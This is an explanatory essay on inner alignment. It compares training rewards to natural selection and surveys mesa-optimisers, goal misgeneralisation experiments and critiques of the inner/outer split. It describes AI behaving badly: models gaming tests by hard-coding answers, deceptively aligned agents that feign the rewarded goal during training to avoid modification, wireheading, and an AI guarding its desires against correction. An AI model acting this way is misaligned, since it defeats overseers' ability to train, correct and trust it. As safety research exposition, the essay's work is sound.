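# Inner alignment and the example of sex and reproduction: why a trained system can want something other than its training reward

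## Training, reward and natural selection

Inner alignment is the agreement between the goal a trained AI system pursues and the score its designers used to train it. AI safety researchers study it because a system can score well throughout training while pursuing a different goal that happened to correlate with the score. In the standard example, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet people want sex and use contraception. How far the comparison holds depends on how machine training and natural selection work.

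### Training a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its parameters. The network takes an input in numerical form (the pixels of a photograph, the words of a sentence), multiplies and adds according to its parameters, and produces an output, such as a label for the photograph or a guess at the next word. A large network has billions of parameters, and nobody sets them by hand. Programmers instead supply a measure of how well the network does and a learning algorithm that searches for parameter settings that do better. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term "inner alignment", describes this process.

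For most networks the learning algorithm is some form of gradient descent. The measure is then usually a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. For every parameter, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly, and it moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new xᵢ = old xᵢ − α · ∂U/∂xᵢ

Here xᵢ is one parameter, U is the loss, ∂U/∂xᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that parameter, and α is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, if a network has a single parameter x and its loss is (x − 3)², then at x = 1 the loss is 4 and the slope is −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step moves x to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56, and the second moves x to 1.72 and lowers the loss to about 1.64. Real training updates all the parameters at once, typically using a new batch of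 examples for each step, and takes a great many steps.

Language models, the networks behind chat assistants, start out this way. The *persona selection model*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes them as "grown" rather than programmed like ordinary software. In the first phase, called pretraining, the network learns to predict what comes next in documents such as news articles, computer code and forum conversations. The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that actually follows. Nobody tells the network how a conversation between two people goes, but parameter settings that help predict such conversations lower the loss, so training keeps them, whatever they do inside the network.

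Designers can write the measure either as a reward to raise or as a loss to lower. The two differ only by a minus sign, and the term "training reward" covers both.

### Reinforcement learning

A network learning to predict text can be corrected against the actual next word, but a robot learning to walk has no list of correct movements to copy. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for cases like the robot's. At each time step, an agent (the network, together with whatever it controls) receives a description of its situation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. The designers decide what to reward. A walking robot might receive reward in proportion to its forward motion, and a chess program might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

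The aim is a high total over time. The usual total is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … = Σ γᵗ · rₜ

In this sum, rₜ is the reward that arrives t steps from now, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 after one step, about 0.35 after ten, and less than 0.00003 after a hundred. With γ = 0.99, it counts for about 0.37 after a hundred steps, so a small change in the discount factor makes a large difference to distant rewards. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Discounting also favours reaching a reward sooner. Without it, an agent that gets 1 for leaving a maze gets the same return whether it walks straight out or wanders for an hour first.

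The agent learns by trying actions, partly at random. In a common family of methods, the algorithm compares the return that followed an action with the average return in that situation. If left turns at a junction have brought an average return of 0.8, and the average for all actions there is 0.5, the algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the agent turns left there more often.

All of this runs on behaviour. The reward depends on what the agent did and what came of it, so two agents that act alike in every training situation collect the same reward, whatever goal or habit lies behind their acts. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case in which designers train an agent on mazes where every door happens to be red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that heads for doors scores 1, and so does an agent that heads for red things. Only a new maze, with a blue door and some red object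 that is not a door, would separate them. (Gradient descent does compute its slopes through the inner workings of the network, so those workings influence which of two equally good solutions training reaches. But the score gives no ground for preferring either.)

The same ambiguity affects current AI systems. Language models sometimes game their tests, for instance by writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers instead of computing them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes several motives that would all produce such behaviour in training. The model might be seeking reward itself or the appearance of success. It might also have a set of narrower drives that happened to be rewarded, or a long-term plan that good scores help it carry out. According to the post, the distinction matters because these motives lead to very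 different behaviour later, when the system has options it never had in training. This argument is theoretical, and the post reports no experiment that tells the motives apart.

Once training stops, the reward has no further influence. The network's parameters stay fixed, and its actions depend on them and on the input it receives.

### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection also keeps what scores well, though nobody designed it and nobody computes a slope. Individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and a variant whose carriers leave more offspring than average makes up a larger share of the next generation. Biologists often describe this with the replicator equation, in which a trait's share x of the population changes at the rate x · (f − f̄). Here f is the fitness of the trait's carriers and f̄ is the average fitness of the population. If 10% of a population carries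 a trait with a fitness of 1.1 and everyone else has a fitness of 1.0, the average is 1.01. The trait's share initially grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, or a little under one percentage point per generation.

Part of the resemblance between natural selection and gradient descent has been proved mathematically. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a training method that uses mutation and selection but does not calculate gradients. The method adds a small random number to every parameter of a network and keeps the change if the loss does not rise. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β sets how strict the selection is, and otherwise restores the old parameters. The random changes point in every direction, but the method rejects uphill changes more often than downhill ones,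 so the changes it keeps point downhill on average. Whitelam and colleagues show that in the limit of small mutations this is gradient descent with added noise, with a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. Their simulations show the correspondence for mutations of ordinary size too, in both shallow and deep networks.

The proof covers a single network that mutates again and again. It does not cover a population of organisms that mate and compete, and Whitelam and colleagues say themselves that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. A looser kinship extends further. *Direct From Darwin* (2026), a paper that derives optimisation algorithms from evolutionary theory, reports a general law due to Frank:

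Δθ = M·f + b + ξ

The change in the parameters θ is a force f, rescaled by a metric M, plus a bias b and noise ξ. Natural selection, gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating all fit this form, with different choices of f, M, b and ξ. The shared form supports the idea that selection and training are both searches guided by a score, but it is too general to predict much about what sort of creature or network either search will find.

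### Inclusive genetic fitness

An individual's success under natural selection depends on how many copies of its genes are passed on, including by relatives, and not only on how many children it has. A honey bee worker has no offspring and spends her life feeding her mother's larvae. Selection has kept the genes that make her do this because the larvae carry copies of them.

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness to handle such cases. Rubin (2024), in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection*, explains it as a count of the offspring an individual causes. One starts with its own offspring and leaves out those it owes to help from others. One then adds the offspring it helps others to have, each weighted by how closely related the other is. Hamilton's rule follows. Selection favours a helpful trait when

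r·B > C

where C is the cost to the helper in offspring, B is the benefit to the recipient in offspring, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Suppose an alarm call costs a bird one chick on average, because the call draws the hawk's attention, and saves three chicks for the neighbour who hears it. If the neighbour is a full sibling, r·B is 1.5, which exceeds 1, and the habit of calling spreads. If the neighbour is a cousin, r·B is 0.375 and the habit dies out. J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins marks the point where the two sides are equal.

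Relatedness in this rule is relative to the population. For simple models, Rubin defines it as the chance that a carrier of the trait interacts with another carrier, minus the chance that a non-carrier interacts with a carrier. If those chances are 60% and 10%, r is 0.5. If they are equal, r is zero, however many genes the whole population shares, and selection does not favor help that reduces the helper's own reproduction.

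A person without children can still have some inclusive fitness, because help to nieces and nephews counts, though at a discount. In biology, "altruism" describes only effects on fitness, and Rubin stresses that it implies nothing about morality or intention. Selection, like training, responds to what a behavior does, whatever the motive behind it. An alarm call that saves three chicks counts the same whether the bird calls from concern, fright or reflex.

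Even inclusive fitness is only a first approximation to what natural selection increases. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as the counterpart of the training reward, but they add in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect their analogy to survive intense scrutiny.

### Why a trait spread and how it works

Biologists ask two different questions about a trait. Scientific American's *The New Meanings of How and Why in Biology?* traces the distinction to a 1961 paper by Ernst Mayr, who used the migration of birds as his example. The question about proximate causes is how a bird's brain steers it south, and the question about ultimate causes is how birds came to make long migrations. *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* says that ultimate explanations concern why a behaviour exists and proximate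 explanations concern how it works. A full account needs both. The paper also warns that some of the literature on human behaviour conflates them.

Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, points out that "ultimate" sometimes means the history of a trait and sometimes its adaptive function, and he recommends dropping the word. For sex and reproduction, the relevant meaning is adaptive function, the effect on fitness that made the trait spread.

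Hunger illustrates both explanations. The ultimate explanation is that animals that felt a strong urge to eat when their energy reserves ran low left more descendants than animals that did not. An animal that runs out of energy dies and, as McCullough (2021) notes in *Hunger*, can no longer reproduce.

In the proximate mechanism of hunger, hormones act on the AgRP neurons, a group of cells in the hypothalamus that drives eating. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation of AgRP neural activity* describes how hunger brings high levels of the hormone ghrelin, which excites these cells, and low levels of leptin and insulin, which normally restrain them. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) briefly switched the cells on in mice before food was available, and the mice went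 on to seek food and eat intensely. They set out to explain a surprising result from recordings of the same cells, which quieten within seconds when the animal detects food, before a meal could have replaced any energy. The cells stay quiet only if signals from the gut follow.

The hunger mechanism responds to hormones in the blood, the sight and smell of food, and signals from the gut, all of which were associated with survival in the environment where it evolved. It does not measure offspring, and a hungry person wants lunch without any hidden calculation about grandchildren. The mechanism also keeps operating when the environment changes. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* suggests that the pull of energy-rich food, which once helped during shortages, may now contribute to overeating and obesity where such food is always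 available.

Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people pursue sex while using contraception to avoid having children. Similarly, a trained AI might pursue something that accompanied high reward during training, rather than the reward itself.

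## Inner and outer alignment defined

A trained AI can pursue something other than its reward only if it pursues something, and many trained systems do not. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimiser narrowly, as a system that internally searches possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented within the system.

A route planner is an optimiser because it compares ways across town and picks the quickest. Gradient descent is also an optimiser, because it searches for network parameters that give few errors. Something made by an optimiser isn't necessarily one itself. The designer of a bottle cap searched through possible tools for one that would hold water, but the cap doesn't search for anything. Similarly, a trained network that labels photographs usually turns pixels into a label without weighing alternatives.

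The definition concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone cannot show whether a system meets it. A chess program that looks up stored replies in an enormous table could play the same moves as one that looks ahead, but only the program that looks ahead would meet the definition.

### Learned optimisers

Training can in principle produce a network that is itself an optimiser. The learning algorithm searches for parameters, and the finished network searches for actions. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer, taking "mesa" as the opposite of "meta"; a plainer name is learned optimiser. The term refers to the whole network, not to a smaller agent inside it. The objective that the network uses in its own search is the learned objective (their mesa-objective). Programmers write the training reward (their base objective), but the learned objective is whatever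 the learning algorithm happened to find that led to good scores.

Some tasks give training little reason to produce a searcher. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play at noughts and crosses. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strongest programs in 2019 relied on a search that their programmers had built in. Hubinger and colleagues sketch the trade-off with a toy model. They measure search in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate strategies. Suppose the environment contains N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy, and the learning algorithm has P bits to spend. A network able to do x bits of searching costs f(x) bits to find. The learning algorithm has to spread the remainder over all N situations, while the network can put its full x bits into whichever situation it meets. The total for each situation is

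(P − f(x))/N + x

If, for illustration, P = 1,000 and f(x) = 20x, then with 10 kinds of situation the total is 100 − x, and the best network does no searching and relies on ready-made habits. With 100 kinds the total is 10 + 0.8x, and the best network searches as much as the budget allows, which is 50 bits. In this model, varied environments therefore favour learned optimisers, though Hubinger and colleagues say the model rests on questionable simplifications. They expected learned optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. Whether an agent needs an internal search to pursue the wrong goal is a separate question.

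### What training selects

The learned objective affects the training reward only through the network's behaviour, which Hubinger and colleagues express in two lines:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where

π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π for a policy, a rule that determines what to do in each situation. O_base is the training reward, O_mesa is the learned objective, and E is an average over the situations that come up. "argmax_θ" means "the θ that maximizes the quantity that follows".

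In the lower line, a network with parameters θ has some objective O_mesa and follows π_θ, the policy that does best by that objective. The upper line then compares parameter settings by the training reward their policies earn, and training selects the one with the highest reward, θ*. Since O_mesa does not appear in the upper line, two networks with different objectives tie whenever their policies earn the same reward in training. The formula is an idealisation because it assumes that the network finds the best possible policy for its objective and that training finds the best possible network.

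An observer might try to infer a system's objective from its behaviour using inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that look for a reward that would explain an agent's actions. The behavioural objective is the reward these methods would recover if they worked perfectly. Even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, but it is a trivial one that gives the cap a perfect score for behaving exactly like a bottle cap. A learned optimiser's behaviour comes from its learned objective, so an observer can learn something useful from its behavioural objective.

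Two kinds of mismatch can make a system act differently from what its designers want. Outer alignment means that the training reward matches what the designers want, and inner alignment means that the learned objective matches the training reward. Inner misalignment arises within the machine learning system, and outer misalignment arises between the system and the people outside it. *Inner Alignment*, an unofficial plain-language guide to the paper, points out that even a perfect reward function would ensure only outer alignment.

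### The red-door maze

In the maze whose training doors are all red, the designers reward exactly what they want, which is finding doors, so outer alignment holds. Two objectives are in play:

O_base = 1 if the agent reaches a door, 0 otherwise

O_alt = 1 if the agent reaches something red, 0 otherwise

Suppose one setting of the parameters, θ₁, produces an agent that searches for routes to doors, and another, θ₂, produces one that searches for routes to red things. Both agents receive a reward of 1 in every training maze, so they score equally on the upper line of the formula.

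After training, the agents enter a maze with a blue door and a red box in a dead end. The θ₁ agent goes to the door, which would have earned a training reward of 1. The θ₂ agent goes to the box just as skilfully, which would have earned 0. Hubinger and colleagues call the θ₁ agent robustly aligned and the θ₂ agent pseudo-aligned. A third agent that got lost among the new colours would have lost competence, but the θ₂ agent is still competent and uses its skill for something nobody asked for.

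Training may even select for the wrong objective. In the *Inner Alignment* guide's version of the maze, the designers reward the agent for finding the shortest way out as quickly as possible, and in every training maze that route runs through a series of red doors. An agent that looks only for the next red door can stop exploring side passages as soon as it finds one, so it finishes sooner and scores better than an agent that solves the whole maze. The guide admits that the example is contrived.

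A different toy case shows that more informative data would not always help. In it, a lamp turns on only when a button was pressed ten seconds earlier, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that wants to press buttons and an agent that wants lamplight will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward shows that it comes from the lamp, but selecting agents by their behaviour cannot use that information, because both agents behave identically.

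### Failures of the reward itself

In an outer failure, the system does what it is rewarded for, but the designers dislike the result. Byrnes (2022), in *The alignment problem*, part of a series on brain-like AI, mentions a program trained to play Tetris that learned to survive forever by pausing the game. If the program's goal was survival, its inner alignment was perfect. The score failed to capture what people mean by playing Tetris. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, say such errors arise partly because reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For instance, designers might reward a cleaning robot for using detergent, because detergent usually helps, and then find the robot pouring it over a clean floor.

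A small change to the maze produces a system that fails at both outer and inner alignment. Suppose the designers want the agent to leave a building, but reward it for reaching any door, including cupboard doors, and every door in training is red. The reward is wrong, because an agent that pursued it faithfully would settle for a cupboard. If the agent instead learned to seek red things, then in a building with blue doors it may end up beside a red fire extinguisher, having neither left the building nor reached a door. Rewarding only exits would fix the reward, but the agent could still learn to seek red things if all the exits in training were red.

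### How a wrong objective gets through training

The colour example involves a simple coincidence. Hubinger and colleagues describe other ways a learned objective can match the reward during training but diverge from it later, mostly using hypothetical cleaning robots as examples.

The objective may be a proxy, something that goes along with the reward in training. Take a robot whose objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. Sweeping leaves the floor clean, so the robot earns its reward. Offered a way to put the dust back, it will scatter the dust and sweep again, because every round counts. For this robot a clean floor is only a side effect. Another robot wants as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning the floor is its means to that end. It works well until it discovers the soil in a potted plant. The general condition for proxy alignment is that, in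 training, some factor raises both the learned objective and the training reward, so that a robot that pursues this factor for the sake of its own objective also collects the reward. (Proxies can also save a system a good deal of calculation.)

In approximate alignment, the learned objective differs slightly from the training reward because the network cannot represent the reward exactly. If the reward counted every particle of dust and the network could represent only a rough cleanliness score, the robot's goal would contain small errors. These might be harmless in ordinary rooms but do a lot of harm in a room where the rough score was badly off.

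Suboptimality alignment depends on a mistake. Imagine a robot that wants to minimise the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it cleans up is destroyed. It cleans diligently and scores well until it learns that the dirt only moves to a bin, and then it has no reason to clean. Better information makes this robot less useful, whereas we would expect it to help a robot that shared the designers' goal but made mistakes. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a more realistic variant, in which a system knows one simple strategy for its objective, which happens to suit the designers, and later works out a complicated one that does not.

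### Adopting a goal and knowing about it

With enough varied training, an advanced system will probably need accurate information about the training reward in order to score well. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two places where that information can end up. In internalisation, training adjusts the learned objective until it matches the reward, so the system wants what training rewards. In modelling, the information enters the system's beliefs about the world, and its objective can stay the same. Byrnes illustrates the difference with a thought experiment from Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humanity and meant people to eat their own children. People would understand what their makers intended and still not eat their children. In an intermediate case, corrigible alignment, the objective points to the system's own beliefs about the reward, roughly "do whatever the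 reward turns out to favour", so the system behaves better as its information improves.

A system is deceptively aligned when it knows the training reward, has a different objective, and scores well so that training will not change that objective. Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for this. The system's objective must extend beyond the next update to its parameters, the system must know that training selects it for some particular result, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. They illustrate the incentive with an agent in a small grid that runs five times, twice in training and three times afterwards. The reward is for reaching corner A, but the agent wants to reach corner B as many times as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its goal to A, and it visits B only once. If it goes to A on both training runs, it keeps its goal and can visit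 B on all three remaining runs, so an agent that understands the set-up will look aligned throughout training.

### Reward as a shaping tool

All these definitions treat the training reward as a goal that a system might adopt. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks this misdescribes what reward does. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) compares reward to a chisel. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and those are seldom about reward. When someone goes out for pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, which were about the friends, the way to the restaurant and the slice on the plate. Similarly, if a trainer presses a reward button whenever an AI puts rubbish in a bin, this strengthens the computations that recognised the rubbish and moved the gripper. The AI may later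 find out what the button does, but its training has only reinforced thoughts about rubbish, so it has no particular motive to seize the button.

Turner argues that reward will not be an agent's main motive by default, though he doesn't rule out reward-seeking. He thinks that some people care about reward for its own sake, and that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. One objection to his claim is that training keeps the agents with the most reward and so must favour agents that seek it. Turner replies that this selects equally for everything that reliably accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

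In a note added in 2023, Turner also restricted his claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies directly from the rewards it receives, without using a model of the world to predict the results of its actions. According to a forum question titled *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against him that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is clearly right about some designs. An agent built to use a model of the world to search for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward, because its programmers gave it that aim. Language models that hard-code the answers to a test are a weaker counterexample, since a model that had only learned a habit of making tests pass would write the same code.

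Turner's view so far is compatible with the two-part division and supports half of it, since it gives a reason to expect the learned objective to differ from the reward. His later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues against the division itself. It criticizes the strategy of writing a reward that captures what people want, training on it, and getting the AI to care about that reward and nothing else. Suppose the aim is an AI that makes diamonds. An AI that cares about high marks for its diamond-making plans does not care about diamonds, and it gains from any plan that fools the grader. Turner is 95% confident that real-world scoring rules will have such loopholes for a very capable AI to find.

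He considers the effort unnecessary as well. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, which works even though the treat does not represent what the trainer ultimately wants. Turner also points to how people acquire their values. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends acts from a loyalty that past rewards helped to form, but he is not maximising the output of his brain's reward system. By the definitions above, that loyalty is a failure of inner alignment, but Turner considers it a good thing. He concludes that trying to eliminate such failures rules out the only process known to have produced human values.

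In the essay, an imagined defender of the division objects that people built aeroplanes without flapping wings, so the way human values form need not be a guide for AI. Turner accepts that the differences between humans and AI matter, and he gives the human evidence a weight of about one bit, or a factor of two in the odds. He also grants that designers control rewards far better than they control learned values, and that they should reward wins in chess, where winning has an exact definition.

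Another reply is that the terms were never meant to sort every alignment problem. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted by Turner, says that one cannot generally look at a system and label one part outer and another inner. He mostly uses the terms for a two-step plan in which developers find an objective that captures what people want, then build a system that has internalised it. Hubinger later redefined both terms in a similar way. In his newer version, outer alignment means finding a reward such that a model optimising it would be desirable, and inner alignment means having a training rationale that results in such a model.

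This reply answers a good part of Turner's case. His arguments count against inner alignment as a target, but the definitions still describe how a system can go wrong, and he uses them himself to describe the soldier. Designers who drop the target would also have the hard problem of working out which history of rewards produces which goals. Turner agrees that a precise theory is unlikely to arrive in time, but he thinks even rough attempts to trace the process are worthwhile.

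### Problems that cross the division

Byrnes calls the division an excellent starting point, but he doubts that its two halves have separate solutions. He uses the terms a little differently, for brain-like AI. In such a system, programmers write a reward function that keeps operating while the AI learns, and a learned value function estimates how much reward each plan will bring. Outer alignment means that the reward function fits the designers' intentions, and inner alignment means that the value function predicts reward correctly.

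A capable AI could wirehead, which means hacking into its own reward function and setting the reward as high as it will go. A value function that predicts reward perfectly will rate this plan extremely highly, and the AI will carry it out. If the value function doesn't rate the plan highly, it is making a prediction error, which is inner misalignment by definition. Some updates that improve inner alignment therefore make the AI more dangerous. Byrnes proposes judging each update by whether it brings the AI's estimate of its plans closer to what the designers intended. For the same reason, he favours tools that address inner and outer alignment together, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. These tools could connect the designers' intentions to the AI's goals without relying on the reward.

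The dilemma depends on what "reward" means. If it means the number the machine physically computes, hacking the machine raises it, but if it means a mathematical rule such as "1 for reaching a door", an agent that has internalised the rule gains nothing by tampering with the counter. Turner asks for the same distinction between a loss as a physical process and a loss as a mathematical function. Hubinger and colleagues' maze uses the mathematical sense, so the dilemma does not arise there.

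Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, divides the problem in a complementary way by asking how long reward should go on changing what an AI wants. If the changes stop too soon, the AI may be left with uncorrected desires, which is how Byrnes describes goal misgeneralisation. If they continue, the desires fit the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. In this kind of failure, called specification gaming, an AI rewarded for positive human feedback might kidnap the families of the people who give it.

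Byrnes doubts that there is a right moment to stop training. An AI being trained for honesty may learn to avoid getting caught misleading people before it learns to avoid misleading them, because it directly encounters the annoyance that follows getting caught. Its desires would then be wrong from the start. A capable AI might also prevent its designers from deciding when its desires stop changing. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become someone who craves them, and an AI could similarly preserve its desires, good or bad, by avoiding experiences that would change them.

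## Goal misgeneralisation and what inner alignment explains about it

The red-door maze and the cleaning robots were thought experiments. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported what they describe as the first demonstrations of such failures in trained agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In goal misgeneralisation, an agent in situations unlike its training keeps its skills but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else. This definition concerns behaviour, so an agent can meet it even if it isn't a learned optimiser.

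To make "appears to pursue" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path an agent takes, one in terms of goals and one in terms of fixed rules:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here τ is the path, R is a goal the agent might have, d is a fixed rule for turning what it sees into moves, and η is the weight each goal or rule has before anyone looks at the path. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new setting is low and p_agt is on average larger than p_dev. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a 0.9999 probability of goal-directedness for paths that led reliably to the goal's old location, and about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random, imitating an agent that had memorised one route and lost it. The calculation becomes intractable in large environments,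 so for their video-game agents they instead proposed a plausible goal that fitted the behaviour.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds a condition about ability. On its definition, a model in a new setting behaves as though it were doing a different task, even though it could do the intended one. "Could" means that a little tuning or a better prompt would be enough. The two definitions may give different results for an agent that runs past a coin because it fails to recognise coins in unfamiliar places. Langosco and colleagues would count this as goal misgeneralisation, but Shah and colleagues would first ask whether a little tuning would make the agent collect the coin.

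One of Shah and colleagues' examples shows how goal misgeneralisation differs from a loss of competence. An agent in a simulated 3D world has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. In training, a partner that knows the order often leads the way, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of competence. When they instead gave it a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent still avoided every obstacle, but it followed the partner and repeatedly lost reward. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included its rewards.

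The reward in that experiment was correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from a badly specified reward. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) mentions an experiment with a badly specified reward, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no better at being right. Those systems scored well on the measure used to train them, whereas a system that misgeneralises its goal scores badly on that measure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) says that reward tampering can be seen as a kind of goal misgeneralisation, but this fits only if "reward" means the designers' rule and not the number the machine records.

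### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game, to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates an endless supply of levels, but the coin is always at the far right.

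Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. They then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, moving right and getting the coin had earned exactly the same reward.

When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere in the level. It took more variety to stop the agent relying on location in a maze game where a mouse had to reach some cheese. Langosco and colleagues first kept the cheese in the top right corner, and the mouse learned to go there. They then placed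 the cheese randomly within larger and larger regions around that corner, and the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

It is less clear whether the coin influenced the original agents at all. An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often such an agent would miss it. Their agents missed it somewhat less often. But Shah and colleagues found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward, which suggests that the coin had no influence.

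Langosco and colleagues also tested what the agent had learned to pursue. Their training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates the reward to come and guides the actor's training. The critic gave high estimates at the end of the level, and in 950 images the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so an actor that had learned to seek whatever the critic rated highly would have stopped there. Instead, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right, the critic had learned to give high estimates near the wall, and neither had learned about the coin. It is therefore hard to say that training gave the system a single objective.

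### Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett suggested in 2019, an agent collects keys and uses each one to open a chest. Only opening a chest earns reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was worth having. They then tested the agents in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless and fetching them only delayed the remaining reward. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen, with chests still unopened.

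Langosco and colleagues report no success rates for this experiment, only a learning curve on which the reward in the key-rich mazes stays much lower than in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives firmer evidence from a later version of the experiment. The training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. Ordinary training still produced agents that put too much effort into keys, unless about 10% of the training mazes were rich in keys.

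Of all these experiments, Keys and Chests most resembles sex and reproduction. A key helps to open a chest, which earns the reward, as sex helps to produce a child, whereas the right-hand end of a CoinRun level was only where the coin happened to be. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents may have learned to seek keys partly because keys turn up more often than the reward does. Both keys and sex remained attractive after they stopped being useful for the original result. The parallel does not extend to contraception, since people who use it know what sex can lead to and take steps to prevent it, whereas the agents never did anything to keep a chest shut.

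Another of Shah and colleagues' games, Monster Gridworld, shares this structure, and the agent itself changes the circumstances, much as people did by inventing contraception. The agent gains 1 for each apple and loses 1 each time a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a monster that runs into a shielded agent is destroyed. The researchers trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters and then kept gathering shields when it could have been eating apples. Training had contained the information it needed to avoid this, because only apples had ever earned reward. But an agent that always preferred shields would have done nearly as well in those short games. Agents trained on games of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents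 trained on 200.

### Language models

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, with no reinforcement learning involved. They gave it a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, in which the computer asks for the value of each unknown and then answers. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns. For 6 + 2, which has none, it responded "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt included an instruction to answer once all the values were known. It behaved as though the task were to ask at least one question before answering.

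A case with higher stakes shows how hard it can be to classify a failure in a real system. Developers had tuned InstructGPT, an early assistant model, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, yet it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. If its training contained few harmful requests, it may have learned to give informative answers whatever the question, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the feedback was at fault. Shah and colleagues leave the question open. They also point out that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples say little about how common it is. (The agent that followed its partner was not designed for this purpose.)

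### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, each with its own objective, so a goal from one stage might survive into the next. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in small mazes. They trained 12 agents to reach one kind of object, such as a red cross, and then trained copies of each on a second kind, producing another 96 agents. To find out what the agents favoured, they placed each one in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including objects with colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training.

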